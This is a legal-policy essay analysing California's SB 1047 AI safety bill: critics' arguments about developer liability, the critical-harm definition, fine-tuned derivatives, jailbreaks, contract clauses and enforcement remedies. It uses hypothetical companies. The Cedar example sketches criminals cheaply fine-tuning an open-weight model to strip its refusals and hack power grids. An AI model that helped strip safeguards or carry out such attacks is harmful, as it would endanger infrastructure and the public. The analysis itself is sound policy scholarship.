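Causation would have been harder to prove. Birch could have answered that the terrorists' disguised questions also got past filters like Alder's, so testing and filtering would have saved nobody. If the court compared Birch's conduct with a release that followed the rules, Birch might have escaped the largest penalty. The Attorney General would have replied that Birch should not have released the model at all, because a model that gave weapons advice to anyone who asked posed an unreasonable risk, and that the attack would have failed without the release. The bill did not specify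 which comparison a court should make.

The hard part of a case against Alder would have been proving a violation. The Attorney General could have looked for a precaution Alder had missed, such as giving detailed biology answers only to verified laboratories, and argued that a reasonable company would have taken it. The four considerations would mostly have favored Alder, but they were not conclusive, so a jury could still have found against it.

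The Attorney General's other option would have been to enforce the ban on release, which did not require proof that Alder was careless. Alder's records would have been important evidence, because developers had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them. If those records showed a 1 in 50 chance that the model would enable a mass killing, a court might well have found the release unlawful. If they showed a chance of 1 in 10 million, the attack itself would not have shown that the release was unlawful.

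In his guide, Zvi Mowshowitz explained that the Attorney General could fine a developer that violated the bill "by failing to take reasonable care" and did harm as a result. His summary describes the case against Birch well but leaves out the ban on release, which would have been the greater danger for Alder.

### Motors and engines after the August amendments

Ng used the motor comparison again on August 29, the day after the Assembly passed the amended bill, in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024). He wrote that a motor manufacturer cannot "guarantee" that nobody will use its motors in a bomb, and that making it liable for such uses would put it in "an impossible situation". He added that computer and pencil manufacturers cannot guarantee that criminals will not use their computers to hack into a bank or that nobody will use their pencils to write illegal speech.

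All of this is true, but the amended bill did not require a guarantee. Ng credited legislators with removing criminal perjury and adding dollar thresholds. He did not mention that they had also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the amendment most relevant to his comparison.

The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and thirteen other business groups made a similar comparison in their September 6 letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. They imagined a law that required the designers of engines "of a certain horsepower" to guarantee that nobody could ever build an unreasonably dangerous car with them, and held the designers "automatically liable" for any harm. The horsepower threshold makes this comparison closer to SB 1047 than Ng's, because the bill also covered only the largest models. But the bill did not require such a guarantee or impose automatic liability, and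 the letter's claim that developers faced liability "regardless of culpability" was wrong about their main safety duties.

The Chamber's comparison drew on a real legal rule. In the letter, the designers were liable even though the engine "was not defective". Under California law, a company that sells a defective motor is strictly liable to the people the defect injures, but a company that sells a sound one is generally not liable for a dangerous product that somebody else builds with it. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring AI developers to consider what criminals might do with a model that worked exactly as intended. But developers would mostly have owed reasonable care, whereas a company that sells a defective motor is liable however careful it was.

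The Chamber also asked whether it could "ever" be reasonable to release a model if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the possibility that a third party would use it for a critical harm. It could, because the bill banned release only when the risk was unreasonable, which implies that some risks were acceptable. The question also conflicts with the phrase "regardless of culpability", since culpability matters if a court has to decide whether a developer behaved reasonably.

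### Whether developers had to foresee every use

In August the Los Angeles Times published an opinion piece about the bill by Last and an opposing one by Paul Lekas, who runs public policy at the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group. Lekas wrote that the bill would in effect force developers "to anticipate and mitigate every possible way that their models might be misused". He said this was impossible, partly because there were no universally accepted technical standards for measuring the risks of the most advanced models.

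Ng's sentence is about both how many misuses a developer had to consider and how successful it had to be in stopping them. Like Li, he was wrong about the number, because the safety duties concerned only critical harms. The work could still have been considerable, since a developer would have had to think about a wide range of uses to find the few that could lead to a catastrophe. But a developer that overlooked something would have failed in its duty of care only if a reasonable developer would have noticed it.

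Brookings replied to a broader version of the same claim, often made by opponents, that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that "every possible use" of a model would be safe. Researchers at Caltech had called this "virtually impossible" in an open letter. Brookings agreed that certainty could not be achieved, but pointed out that when the Caltech researchers released their letter, the bill required only reasonable assurance and stated explicitly that this did not mean certainty.

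Brookings also thought the misreading, which led critics to attack a requirement the bill never contained, had probably helped persuade legislators to drop reasonable assurance.

Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, wrote the piece in favor of the bill. He told readers that the Attorney General could sue to hold companies liable when AI caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Like Ng, he left out the condition that the company had to have violated the bill. A reader who relied on either account could have concluded that a catastrophe was enough to make the developer liable.

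Last and Lekas both compared AI with prescription drugs. Lekas thought the bill was like stopping production of a drug because someone overdosed on it. Last observed that drug companies, like car and airplane manufacturers, have to test their products for safety. Drugs are a better comparison than motors because companies in the United States must test drugs before selling them, and regulators consider the risk of abuse. SB 1047 would have been less strict than drug law in one way, since developers would not have needed the state's approval before releasing a model.

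### Vague standards and hindsight

Ng made a better argument between his two uses of the motor comparison. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter he wrote before the August amendments, Ng (2024) imagined a developer releasing a model with safeguards it "genuinely felt were reasonable". Several years later, if opinions about AI had changed, an "aggressive prosecutor" might persuade a jury that the safeguards had not been reasonable. Ng argued that nobody can be sure what a future jury will think.

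With this argument, Ng accepts that liability depended on the developer's conduct, which he had denied in comparing models with motors. If harm were enough for liability, the prosecutor would have no reason to argue about safeguards. Ng's words "prosecutor" and "conviction" do not fit the Attorney General's lawsuits, which would have been civil, but his worry is reasonable. Sincerity is not a defense to negligence. Courts are supposed to judge defendants by what they could have known at the time, but people who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were. After thousands of deaths, a jury might find it hard to believe that a careful company could have missed the danger.

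Dean Ball took this argument further in his Hyperdimensional essay on the August amendments, arguing that the bill required developers to meet AI safety standards that did not yet exist. The AI company Anthropic had proposed amendments, and as Ball understood them, a developer's liability would have depended largely on its safety plan. A developer would have been liable if its plan was weaker than its competitors' plans and its model caused a critical harm. Ball noted that some people disputed his reading.

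In the final bill, the plan was only one of the things a court could consider. Ball feared the result would be "in essence, strict liability", especially for developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify.

Quoting the words "reasonable care" does not refute Ball's argument, which is about how the law would have worked in practice. If developers cannot tell what a court will consider careful, they may act as though any catastrophe will ruin them, and the difference between negligence and strict liability will then have little effect on their decisions. The ban on release strengthens his argument because it did not depend on the developer's care.

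But Ball underestimated the role of the safety plan, since three of the four considerations in section 22606(b) concerned it. Alder could have used its plan, its tests and its rivals' plans to defend itself. Under strict liability, none of that evidence would have helped it avoid liability. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would also have had to prove Alder's lack of care, and would have lost if the evidence was evenly balanced.

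Vague standards are also normal in negligence law. Surgeons, bridge engineers and drivers all have to take reasonable care, and no statute tells them exactly what that means in each situation. But courts have decided many thousands of cases about surgeons and drivers, and none about developers whose models helped terrorists. Ball was right that the first few developers to go to court would have faced much more uncertainty than a surgeon does. Later cases and government guidance might have reduced that uncertainty, but Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody knows how quickly.

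### The opposite complaint

Ng and Ball worried that the bill would amount to strict liability, but the legal scholar Gabriel Weil criticized it for not imposing strict liability. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, a May article republished by the Institute for Law & AI, Weil (2024) complained that developers would be liable "only when they fail to adopt specific precautionary measures". The bill's requirements were somewhat broader, since the June 5 text also required any other measures that were "reasonably necessary". But Weil was right that a developer that met all its duties would have owed nothing under the bill, even after a catastrophe.

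Weil's main reason was that nobody knew how to make advanced AI systems safe. If nobody had thought of a better safeguard when a developer released its model, as in Alder's case, the Attorney General would find it extremely difficult to prove that the developer's safeguards were inadequate. Weil wanted companies in Alder's position to pay anyway, so that they would have a reason to look for safeguards that nobody had invented yet. He feared that under the bill they would ask only how to stop the Attorney General from proving a violation.

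Weil thought existing tort law already supported this. American courts impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, if the activity creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. He argued that training the largest AI models met both conditions, although he admitted that courts might be reluctant to treat a kind of software development this way. The second condition is easier to accept, because few companies train such models. In 2024 the evidence for the first, that training them was highly dangerous despite reasonable care, consisted mostly of forecasts.

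Weil's proposal also has to deal with damages that most companies could not pay. At $10 million per death, the attack in the Alder example would cost $50 billion. A company that would go bankrupt at $5 billion has no financial reason to worry about the other $45 billion. Weil proposed requiring developers of hazardous models to buy liability insurance, and letting courts award large punitive damages in less serious cases so that developers would feel the cost of the larger risks before a catastrophe happened. He also criticized the bill for tying its civil penalties to the cost of training a model, which may have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

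Critics usually object that strict liability discourages innovation. Weil replied that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be worth building. But that follows only if developers collect most of the value their models create. A motor manufacturer earns a few dollars from each motor in a dialysis machine, while the patient gets years of life. If the manufacturer also had to pay for the harm done by every bomb containing one of its motors, it might reasonably stop making them. Ng's comparison is therefore a serious argument against the strict liability Weil wanted California to adopt, but SB 1047 did not impose it.

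## The Chamber of Commerce's claim about jailbroken and modified models

Li and Ng objected that developers would be held responsible for misuse in general. The day after Li's article, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) added that this would apply even if someone else had broken the model's safeguards. Its post *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* said the bill made developers liable for failing to block "any and all conceivable uses" that might do harm, "even if a third party jailbreaks the model".

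A jailbreak usually means a trick prompt, which leaves the model itself unchanged. CalChamber also used the word for altering a model, for example by fine-tuning it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The bill had separate rules for altered copies, so the two cases need separate answers.

Like Li's sentence, the phrase "any and all conceivable uses" was wrong because the safety duties concerned only critical harms. The claim about third parties was more accurate, but how accurate depends on which version of the bill CalChamber was describing.

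### How the claim developed

The claim dates from the spring, when the bill gave it more support. On March 26, CalChamber (2024) and seven other business groups wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers could not realistically certify a model as safe "even if someone removes all the protections" they had built into it. The groups cited the definition of "hazardous capability", which then included dangerous abilities that appeared only after modification by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities". CalChamber took this to mean third parties who "essentially jailbreak the model". The next month Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology trade group, quoted the same clause to argue that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm" by later users.

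But the clause described testers, the experts companies hire to find out what a model can do at its worst. Developers had to judge their models by what such experts could get out of them. A developer whose model did badly on that test could not claim the exemption from the bill's main precautions, but it did not owe damages because of what a stranger might later do with the model.

Other parts of the early text came closer to what CalChamber described. The June 5 version required developers to review their safeguards periodically, as reasonably necessary to ensure that users "cannot remove or bypass" them. It also required reasonable safeguards to stop people from using a model to create a derivative model that caused a critical harm. These rules would have been a heavy burden on a company that publishes its model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model responds, because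 the company cannot stop people who download the weights from altering them.

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection deleted the clause about third-party experts, and the enrolled text does not contain the words about bypassing safeguards. In its August post, CalChamber ignored these changes and still complained that developers had to make a "positive safety determination" before training. That was the March text's name for an exemption the committee had abolished seven weeks earlier. CalChamber (2024) repeated the complaint on August 9.

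CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), which other business groups joined, put the claim differently on August 23, five days before the Assembly voted. It told legislators that SB 1047 made developers liable for "any potential harm" from a model that others had built on theirs, "regardless of the acts of intervening third parties". It gave the example of somebody fine-tuning a model on data that the original developer had not used, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy guide from the February after the veto, repeated the claim.

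### How much the model had to contribute

Criminals use roads, phones and search engines, so a law about harm done with a product needs a rule on how much the product must contribute before the law covers the harm. SB 1047 had three such rules in the summer of 2024.

| Text | Required link between model and harm | Harms the definition excluded |
|---|---|---|
| June 5 | The model could help people to cause a listed harm that was "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to a covered model | No separate exclusions |
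| June 20 | The model or a derivative "caused or enabled" the harm | Harm from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible" |
| August 22 and September 3 | The model or a derivative "caused or materially enabled" the harm | Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere; harm by combined software to which the model "did not materially contribute"; harm that the developer's own acts did not cause or materially enable |

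The June 5 rule required comparing a covered model with whatever else an attacker might have used, so a model that only repeated what was in a library book did not meet it.

The Assembly committee thought this comparison excluded too much. The killings in its example of the stabbing robot might not have counted, because the robot's creator could have used a knife instead. Wiener and the bill's sponsors told the committee they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee therefore limited the exclusion to information and dropped the general comparison.

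The committee called its own solution "imperfect" for two reasons. The exclusion would in effect give AI companies some of the protection that Section 230, a federal law, gives to websites that carry other people's words. It also did not account for the possibility that information on the internet had originally come from another advanced AI system. Wiener agreed to keep working on the wording.

The committee did not discuss how removing the comparison affected harms that did not depend on information. Those harms now had only to be "caused or enabled" by a model, and "enabled" is a loose word. An attacker's laptop enables a cyberattack, and so does the electricity that powers it. The July 3 version kept that wording, so the text in print in early August required a weaker link between the model and the harm than the text did in the spring or two weeks later. CalChamber published its August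 post when the definition gave the most support to a complaint about remote uses, but the post did not mention the word "enabled".

The August amendments added "materially". Nathan Calvin explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He considered a bad actor who modifies a safe model to make it highly dangerous. Under ordinary tort law, he wrote, the original developer would not be responsible if the bad actor could "just as easily" have built a dangerous model from scratch and the developer's model had not helped. He wrote that the amendment made clear the bill did not override that standard.

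The bill did not define "materially enabled", and its supporters explained it in slightly different ways. In Calvin's example, the model did not help at all. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for cause", meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a model saves hackers three months of work on an attack they would have completed anyway. Calvin's example does not cover this case, because the model helped, but the summary's test would excuse the developer, because the attack would have happened without the model.

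California courts would probably have started from their usual test in negligence cases, under which the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. The factor has to be more than remote or trivial, and conduct usually fails the test if the same harm would have happened without it. The court would probably have excused the developer in the hackers' case too, unless the three months affected the damage.

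Whether a model made a difference to an attack depends on what the attacker would have used instead. By the time a case came to court, several companies might have been selling equally capable models, and each could have argued that its model made no difference because the attacker would have gone to a competitor. The June 5 rule largely blocked this argument, since it compared the harm with what people could do without any covered model that lacked an exemption. The enrolled text expressly blocked it only for help in the form of information. For other kinds of help, a court would have had to decide whether a developer could use its rivals' equally dangerous products as an excuse.

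### The three exclusions

The California Legislature's enrolled text lists the three exclusions in section 22602(g)(2). LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), which prints the August 22 and September 3 texts side by side, shows that all three already had their final wording on August 22. CalChamber's floor alert, published a day later, did not mention them.

A harm did not count if it came from information the model produced that was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models and their derivatives. The June 20 version had excluded all publicly accessible information, so it could have protected a developer even if the information was scattered across specialist journals that few people would know how to use. Calvin explained that the new wording would not protect a developer whose model combined obscure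 virology papers into a method for making and releasing a bioweapon.

The words "from sources other than" covered models partly addressed the committee's worry about information that came from another AI system. A company could not have defended itself by showing that a competitor's covered model gave the same advice. But if somebody had copied that advice onto a public website, it is unclear whether the website or the model would have counted as the source.

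Smaller models counted as other sources. If a free model that cost $5 million to train could explain the same laboratory step, an ordinary person could have learned it without a covered model, so harm from a covered model's explanation would not have been a critical harm. The exclusion would have protected developers more as cheap models improved.

The exclusion applied only to information. If a model had broken into a water company's network on its own, its developer could not have used the exclusion by showing that hacking manuals were publicly available.

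Under SB 1047, a harm caused by a covered model combined with other software did not count if the model "did not materially contribute" to the other software's ability to cause that harm. This exclusion was necessary because the bill defined "covered model derivative" to include any copy of a model combined with other software. If a criminal added a chatbot to finished malware to answer his accomplices' questions, the whole package would arguably have been a derivative that caused the damage, even though the chatbot had not made the malware any more harmful.

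The definition of critical harm also excluded harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model or derivative did not cause or materially enable. This exclusion mattered for altered copies. Without it, the definition would have covered harm by a derivative that a stranger had changed beyond recognition, even if the original model had made no difference. For unaltered models, the exclusion seems to add little, because if a model materially enabled a harm, then so, in a sense, did the company that created it.

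It also resolves the example in the floor alert. Suppose a group fine-tunes a company's model on its own weapons data and uses the altered copy in an attack. If a small free model would have served the group just as well, the company's release did not materially enable the attack, and the harm was not a critical harm. If only a model as capable as the company's could have turned the data into usable advice, the release did materially enable it. CalChamber's statement that developers would have been liable for "any potential harm" from such a model left out the requirement of material enablement and the need to prove that the company had broken one of its duties.

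Because of the word "storage", a company could have been liable for harm done with stolen weights. If a company left its weights on a badly protected server and thieves used them to attack a hospital network, the Attorney General could have argued that the way the company stored its model had enabled the harm.

CalChamber was partly right about intervening third parties. None of SB 1047's exclusions excused a developer merely because a criminal acting independently did the harm. Negligence law sometimes works the same way. A landlord who ignores complaints about a broken front-door lock can be liable if an intruder attacks a tenant, because the lock is there to keep intruders out. SB 1047 required developers to guard against misuse, so misuse by someone else would not by itself have been a defense.

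### Who was responsible after fine-tuning

Under the enrolled text, the original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned model unless someone else had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million, to fine-tune it. The drafters reached this rule in three steps.

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that, under the May amendments, a model stopped being a derivative once someone fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the limit was 2.5 × 10^25. The amended bill also exempted derivative models from most of its requirements. Because even an unmodified copy was a derivative, a company could have trained a model, copied it onto other machines and argued that the copy was exempt.

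The Assembly committee closed the loophole in June by making developers responsible for their covered models and for the derivatives of those models. It also replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The fixed number favored the developers of very large models. The two limits are equal for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations:

0.25 × (1.2 × 10^26) = 3 × 10^25

Above that size, the fixed limit made the fine-tuner responsible after less fine-tuning. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the old rule would have required more than eight times as much.

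In August the drafters added a condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Calvin described this as a protection for open-source developers, because no agency could lower the figure. He added that people would have had to do more than $10 million of fine-tuning themselves to become developers. Somebody who downloaded a model that others had already fine-tuned at great expense, and then trained it a little more, would have had no duties. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop people from splitting a large project to avoid the limit.

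These protections for fine-tuners also led to CalChamber's complaint. A start-up that spent $2 million fine-tuning a covered model would have had no duties under the bill, and only the company that trained the original would have had any duty concerning the result. CalChamber argued that the bill ignored the "AI value chain", meaning the series of companies that build on each other's models. The drafters had considered the companies further down the chain and decided to exempt nearly all of them. Giving each company duties in proportion to what it changed would have extended the bill to thousands of small businesses, which CalChamber also opposed.

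A company that passed both limits became a developer with its own duties. The Assembly committee wrote that responsibility then "switches over" to the company that did the fine-tuning, which is mostly right. But the original developer's safety protocol still had to address the possibility that people would use its model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause a critical harm. If a model needed only $40 million of extra training to become able to design weapons, its original developer could not safely have ignored that risk just because the company doing the training would also be a developer.

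### The wording of section 22602(f)(3)

The August amendments also produced the badly drafted clause that leaves most fine-tuned copies out of the definition of a derivative. Foley & Lardner (2024) summarized the simpler July definition as including copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, with no mention of cost. A copy fine-tuned with more than that was a new covered model.

In August the drafters added a $10 million cost condition to both definitions. In the definition of a new covered model, it raised the limit, as Calvin described. In the definition of a derivative, it should have had the opposite effect and included copies that were cheaper to make. Instead, section 22602(f)(3) listed copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million.

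A model that only just met both thresholds for initial training would have cost $100 million for 10^26 operations. At that price, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $30 million, so the clause, read literally, covered only fine-tuning that cost between $10 million and $30 million. Ordinary fine-tuning costs far less. If the price of computing had fallen by more than two thirds, the clause would have covered nothing, because 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost less than $10 million.

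Lawyers who summarized the bill disagreed about what the clause meant. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) repeated it literally. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, wrote that the fine-tuning had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which would have made every such copy both a derivative and a new covered model. Pillsbury, another law firm, counted any fine-tuned covered model as a derivative. The supporters' summary counted any copy or modified version.

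The mistake would probably have helped a developer little, even if a judge had read the clause literally. The definition of a derivative also included any copy of a covered model "combined with other software". The Attorney General could have pointed out that people nearly always run a fine-tuned model inside another program, such as a chat application or an automated agent, which made the model a derivative regardless of what the fine-tuning had cost.

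The developer also could not release its original model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would "materially enable" a critical harm. If anyone could modify the model for $50,000 so that it gave weapons advice, the original was dangerous to release, however the bill classified the altered copy.

### An attack tool built on an open-weight model

Suppose a company called Cedar trains a covered model and publishes its weights. Two years later, criminals use a program that includes Cedar's model to attack several electricity companies. The attack destroys equipment and causes $800 million in damage. The target and the amount of damage meet the requirements for a critical harm, so the remaining question is what part Cedar's model played.

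In one version of the story, the criminals buy finished malware that exploits known flaws in the companies' control systems. They add Cedar's model to translate the malware's menus and write ransom notes in good English. Their program combines a copy of a covered model with other software, so it is a derivative, and it carried out the attack. But the malware would have destroyed the same equipment without the model, so the model did not materially contribute to the malware's ability to do damage, and the harm is not a critical harm. If Cedar had skipped its safety tests, it would have broken the bill's rules, but the violation would not have caused the blackout.

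In another version, the criminals spend $50,000 fine-tuning Cedar's model until it no longer refuses to help with hacking. They connect it to ordinary network tools and give it a list of electricity companies. The model searches the networks, finds previously unknown flaws, writes programs to exploit them and changes its approach when the companies' engineers respond. The criminals could not have done any of this themselves.

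Here the model contributed nearly everything. The information exclusion does not help Cedar, because the flaws were not public and the model acted on what it found. Nor does the exclusion about the developer's own acts, because the criminals would not have had a capable model if Cedar had not released one. Cedar could have argued that the altered copy was not a derivative because the fine-tuning cost so little. The Attorney General would have given the two answers described above.

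The attack is therefore a critical harm, but to hold Cedar liable, the Attorney General would still have had to prove that it had broken one of its duties. Suppose that before the release Cedar had paid experts to remove the safeguards and try to make the model attack a copy of an industrial network, and that the experts had failed. If the criminals succeeded two years later using a technique nobody had foreseen, Cedar probably took reasonable care. If Cedar had instead tested the model only with its safeguards in place, even though it was about to publish the weights, the Attorney General would have had a strong case.

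In a less clear case between these two, the criminals are competent programmers who use Cedar's model to write routine parts of the malware, and they finish in two months instead of five. Under the June 5 rule, the Attorney General would have had to show that the attack was significantly more difficult without a covered model, and three extra months might not have been enough. Under the July 3 wording, the model "enabled" the attack in at least a loose sense. Under the enrolled wording, the lawyers would have argued about whether saving three months was material. Cedar would probably have won. It would have argued that the criminals could have used one of several smaller models for this work, and pointed out that the cyberattack provision required a model to conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it, which writing routine code arguably does not do.

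### What the duties did require

CalChamber was right that a developer could not have defended itself simply by saying that a user had jailbroken its model. The bill required the developer, before training, to set up reasonable protections against "misuse" and "unsafe post-training modifications" of the copies it controlled. The developer's testing procedure had to assess the risks of such modifications, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". The duty of reasonable care before release also covered derivatives of the model.

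A chatbot developer that ignored a well-known jailbreak for months would have found it hard to show that it had taken reasonable care, but it would have had a good defense if someone had invented a new jailbreak the week after thorough testing. CalChamber's phrase "failing to foresee and block" did not distinguish between these cases.

The duties would have been hardest on companies that publish their models' weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, ban users and fix weaknesses after release. But a company that publishes the weights can do none of this to copies on other people's computers, so it has to take nearly all its precautions before release. The testing procedure could take safeguards into account only "as appropriate", and relying on safeguards that people who downloaded the model could remove in an afternoon would hardly have been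 appropriate. Whether an open model could legally be released would therefore have depended mainly on what it could do without its safeguards.

CalChamber concluded that the bill was "foreclosing" the open release of large models. The bill would have done so only for models that could cause catastrophes once somebody removed their safeguards, as its drafters intended. In June 2024 the Assembly committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm, though covered models would have used far more computing power. A company could have published the weights of a covered model if careful tests showed that people could not make it dangerous at a modest cost. The law would have become more restrictive as models became more capable, so companies that planned to keep publishing their best models had good reason to worry.

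In its March letter, CalChamber argued that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm". That user would have been liable anyway under existing criminal and tort law, as CalChamber acknowledged in its 2025 guide. The disagreement was about whether anyone else should be liable too. One argument for including developers is that they can test a model before anyone misuses it, while terrorists who cause billions of dollars in damage usually cannot pay for it, and some are dead or abroad by the time a case reaches court. But a developer cannot know its users' intentions, and if it has to consider every serious crime a stranger might commit, it may withhold a model that would have done much good. CalChamber could have argued for its side of this policy choice without claiming that liability under the bill fell "automatically" on developers.

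### The ban on shifting liability by contract

CalChamber could have made a stronger point with section 22606(c)(1) of the enrolled text. Software suppliers often require customers to indemnify them, meaning to pay for any losses that the customers' own conduct causes. The section blocked this usual way of dealing with risks that companies do not control.

The section voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to somebody else in exchange for access, and any term that would "waive, preclude, or burden" the enforcement of that liability. It specifically mentioned contracts of adhesion, whose standard terms customers must accept unchanged to get the product.

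Suppose Cedar sold a large logistics company access to its model, and the contract required the company to repay any penalty Cedar owed because of the company's use. If the company's staff removed the safeguards and caused a catastrophe, and a court found that Cedar had released the model after inadequate testing, Cedar would have had to pay the penalty and could not have recovered the money under that term, even if the logistics company had behaved far worse.

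The rule was sensibly meant to stop developers from using standard user agreements to pass the cost of their own violations to customers who had no way of testing the model. But large businesses can hire experts, negotiate prices and buy insurance, and some might have accepted the risk in return for a discount. The section did not distinguish between them and individuals who accept a standard user agreement.

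The section covered only violations of the bill, so Cedar could still have required customers to cover copyright claims or negligence suits brought under other laws, as far as those laws allowed. It could also have forbidden customers to remove safeguards, cut off those who did, and sued them for breach of contract over losses other than its own liability under the bill.

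## The claim that developers were liable only after a catastrophe

Li, Ng and CalChamber all made SB 1047 sound harsher than it was, but the bill's own author, Senator Wiener, sometimes made it sound milder. On July 1, 2024, he wrote to two of the bill's opponents, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He told them that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer failed to evaluate a covered model's safety or "take steps to mitigate catastrophic risk", and "if a catastrophe then occurs" (Wiener 2024, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*).

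Wiener was wrong that a developer could be liable only after a catastrophe, though he was right that the developer had to have done something wrong, a condition that Ng's motor comparison left out. He had a reason to stress how narrow the bill was, because he was comparing it with ordinary lawsuits, which anyone harmed by a model can bring.

If Wiener's sentence had been accurate, a company could have skipped every required test, and the state could have done nothing until the company's model helped to kill people or wreck a power grid. That is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same letter, where he wrote that the bill made safety measures "a matter of law rather than merely voluntary commitments", because a law that nobody can enforce until after a disaster is not much stronger than a voluntary commitment.

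### What the June text allowed

According to LegiScan, the June 20 version of the bill was in print when Wiener wrote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had shaped that version but left enforcement for later. The committee's summary of the enforcement rules closely matches the June 5 text on LegiPlex.

Under the June 5 text, the Attorney General could sue after finding that somebody was violating the bill. A court could then issue an injunction, including an order to delete the model, but only in response to death, bodily harm, harm to property, theft, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Separate paragraphs that did not mention harm let the court award damages, order a full shutdown, or impose a civil penalty.

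If a company had released a covered model in March 2026 without running any of the required tests, and no harm had resulted, the Attorney General could have sought a civil penalty immediately. By Wiener's account, no one could have sued.

The Assembly committee described the harm condition slightly more broadly than the June 5 text did. In its summary, the committee listed injunctions, damages and shutdown orders, and said "these remedies" were available only in response to harm or imminent risk. But it put the civil penalty in a separate sentence after that condition. Even for the other remedies, the harm could be of any size, and a theft or an imminent threat that had not yet hurt anybody was enough.

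The June 5 text also postponed some remedies. Courts could not impose civil penalties or order deletion for violations before January 1, 2026, and could not award damages for violations before July 1, 2025. Until 2026 they also could not shut down a model unless it presented an imminent threat to public safety. This limit would have been pointless if shutdowns always required such a threat, so the drafters must have expected courts to have wider shutdown powers from 2026.

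Wiener may have been thinking of the new enforcement rules he had promised the Assembly committee. But Calvin listed the harm condition on civil penalties among the August changes, so the July text evidently did not include it. Even that condition did not require a catastrophe.

### The August change

The August amendments limited developers' civil penalties to violations that cause harm or amount to an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Brookings reported that Anthropic had requested the change. Calvin said it responded to companies and others who worried about "premature enforcement".

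The same amendments in effect moved the harm condition from injunctions to fines, and stopped naming deletion and full shutdown as remedies. Under the June text, the Attorney General could have had a careless company fined before anyone was hurt, but could have obtained an injunction only if somebody was in imminent danger. The enrolled text would have let the Attorney General ask for an injunction right away, but seek a fine only after harm or imminent danger.

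There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's request. It is hard to show that a safety plan is bad before anything has gone wrong, especially when experts still disagree about how to test these models. A company that could be penalized at that stage might put its effort into whatever the Attorney General's lawyers would find easiest to check. If the state can penalize only violations that do damage or create real danger, the company has more freedom to work out which precautions help.

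But waiting for harm makes the penalty a weak deterrent. Suppose a company can save $5 million by skipping its tests, and the chance that skipping them leads to any harm is 1 in 1,000. If the largest penalty is $15 million and the company pays it only after harm, the expected penalty is:

0.001 × $15 million = $15,000

If the state could impose the same penalty whenever it discovered that the company had skipped the tests, and had a 50% chance of discovering it, the expected penalty would be $7.5 million, and the company would be better off running the tests. Possible damages would add to the expected cost of skipping them, up to the value of the company's assets.

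Brookings called the narrowing of penalties the most significant amendment and thought it "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. Calvin thought the narrower penalties still protected the public. Brookings was right that the bill lost a useful deterrent, but it overstated the loss because it thought the Attorney General could no longer sue at all until critical harm was imminent.

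### What the Attorney General could ask for

Section 22606(a) of the California Legislature's enrolled text let the Attorney General bring a civil action "for a violation of this chapter". The right to sue therefore depended only on a violation, and most of the seven kinds of relief listed in the section did not depend on harm.

| Paragraph | Remedy | What triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | Civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a subsequent violation | A violation, from January 1, 2026, that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or theft or misappropriation of property, or that was an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
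| (2) | The civil penalty that the Labor Code already set for mistreating whistleblowers | A violation of the bill's whistleblower rules that would also violate the Labor Code |
| (3) | Civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a subsequent one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations | A computing-cluster operator's failure to meet its duties, or certain violations by an auditor |
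| (4) | An injunction, or a declaration that a company had broken the law | Any violation |
| (5) | Damages, and punitive damages under the Civil Code | Any violation, though damages require a loss |
| (6) | Attorney's fees and costs | Any violation |
| (7) | Any other relief the court thought appropriate | Any violation |

Only paragraph (1) mentions harm, and it does not use the term "critical harm." The drafters defined that term at length and used it throughout the safety duties, so a court would probably have assumed that they left it out of the penalty clause on purpose. The clause also sets no minimum amount of harm. In principle, a violation that destroyed one person's laptop could have led to a penalty, although the Attorney General would have been very unlikely to sue over so small a loss.

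Other remedies had conditions that came from outside the bill. Punitive damages under the Civil Code require clear and convincing proof that the defendant acted with malice, oppression or fraud. A company that made an honest mistake in its testing would not normally have had to pay them.

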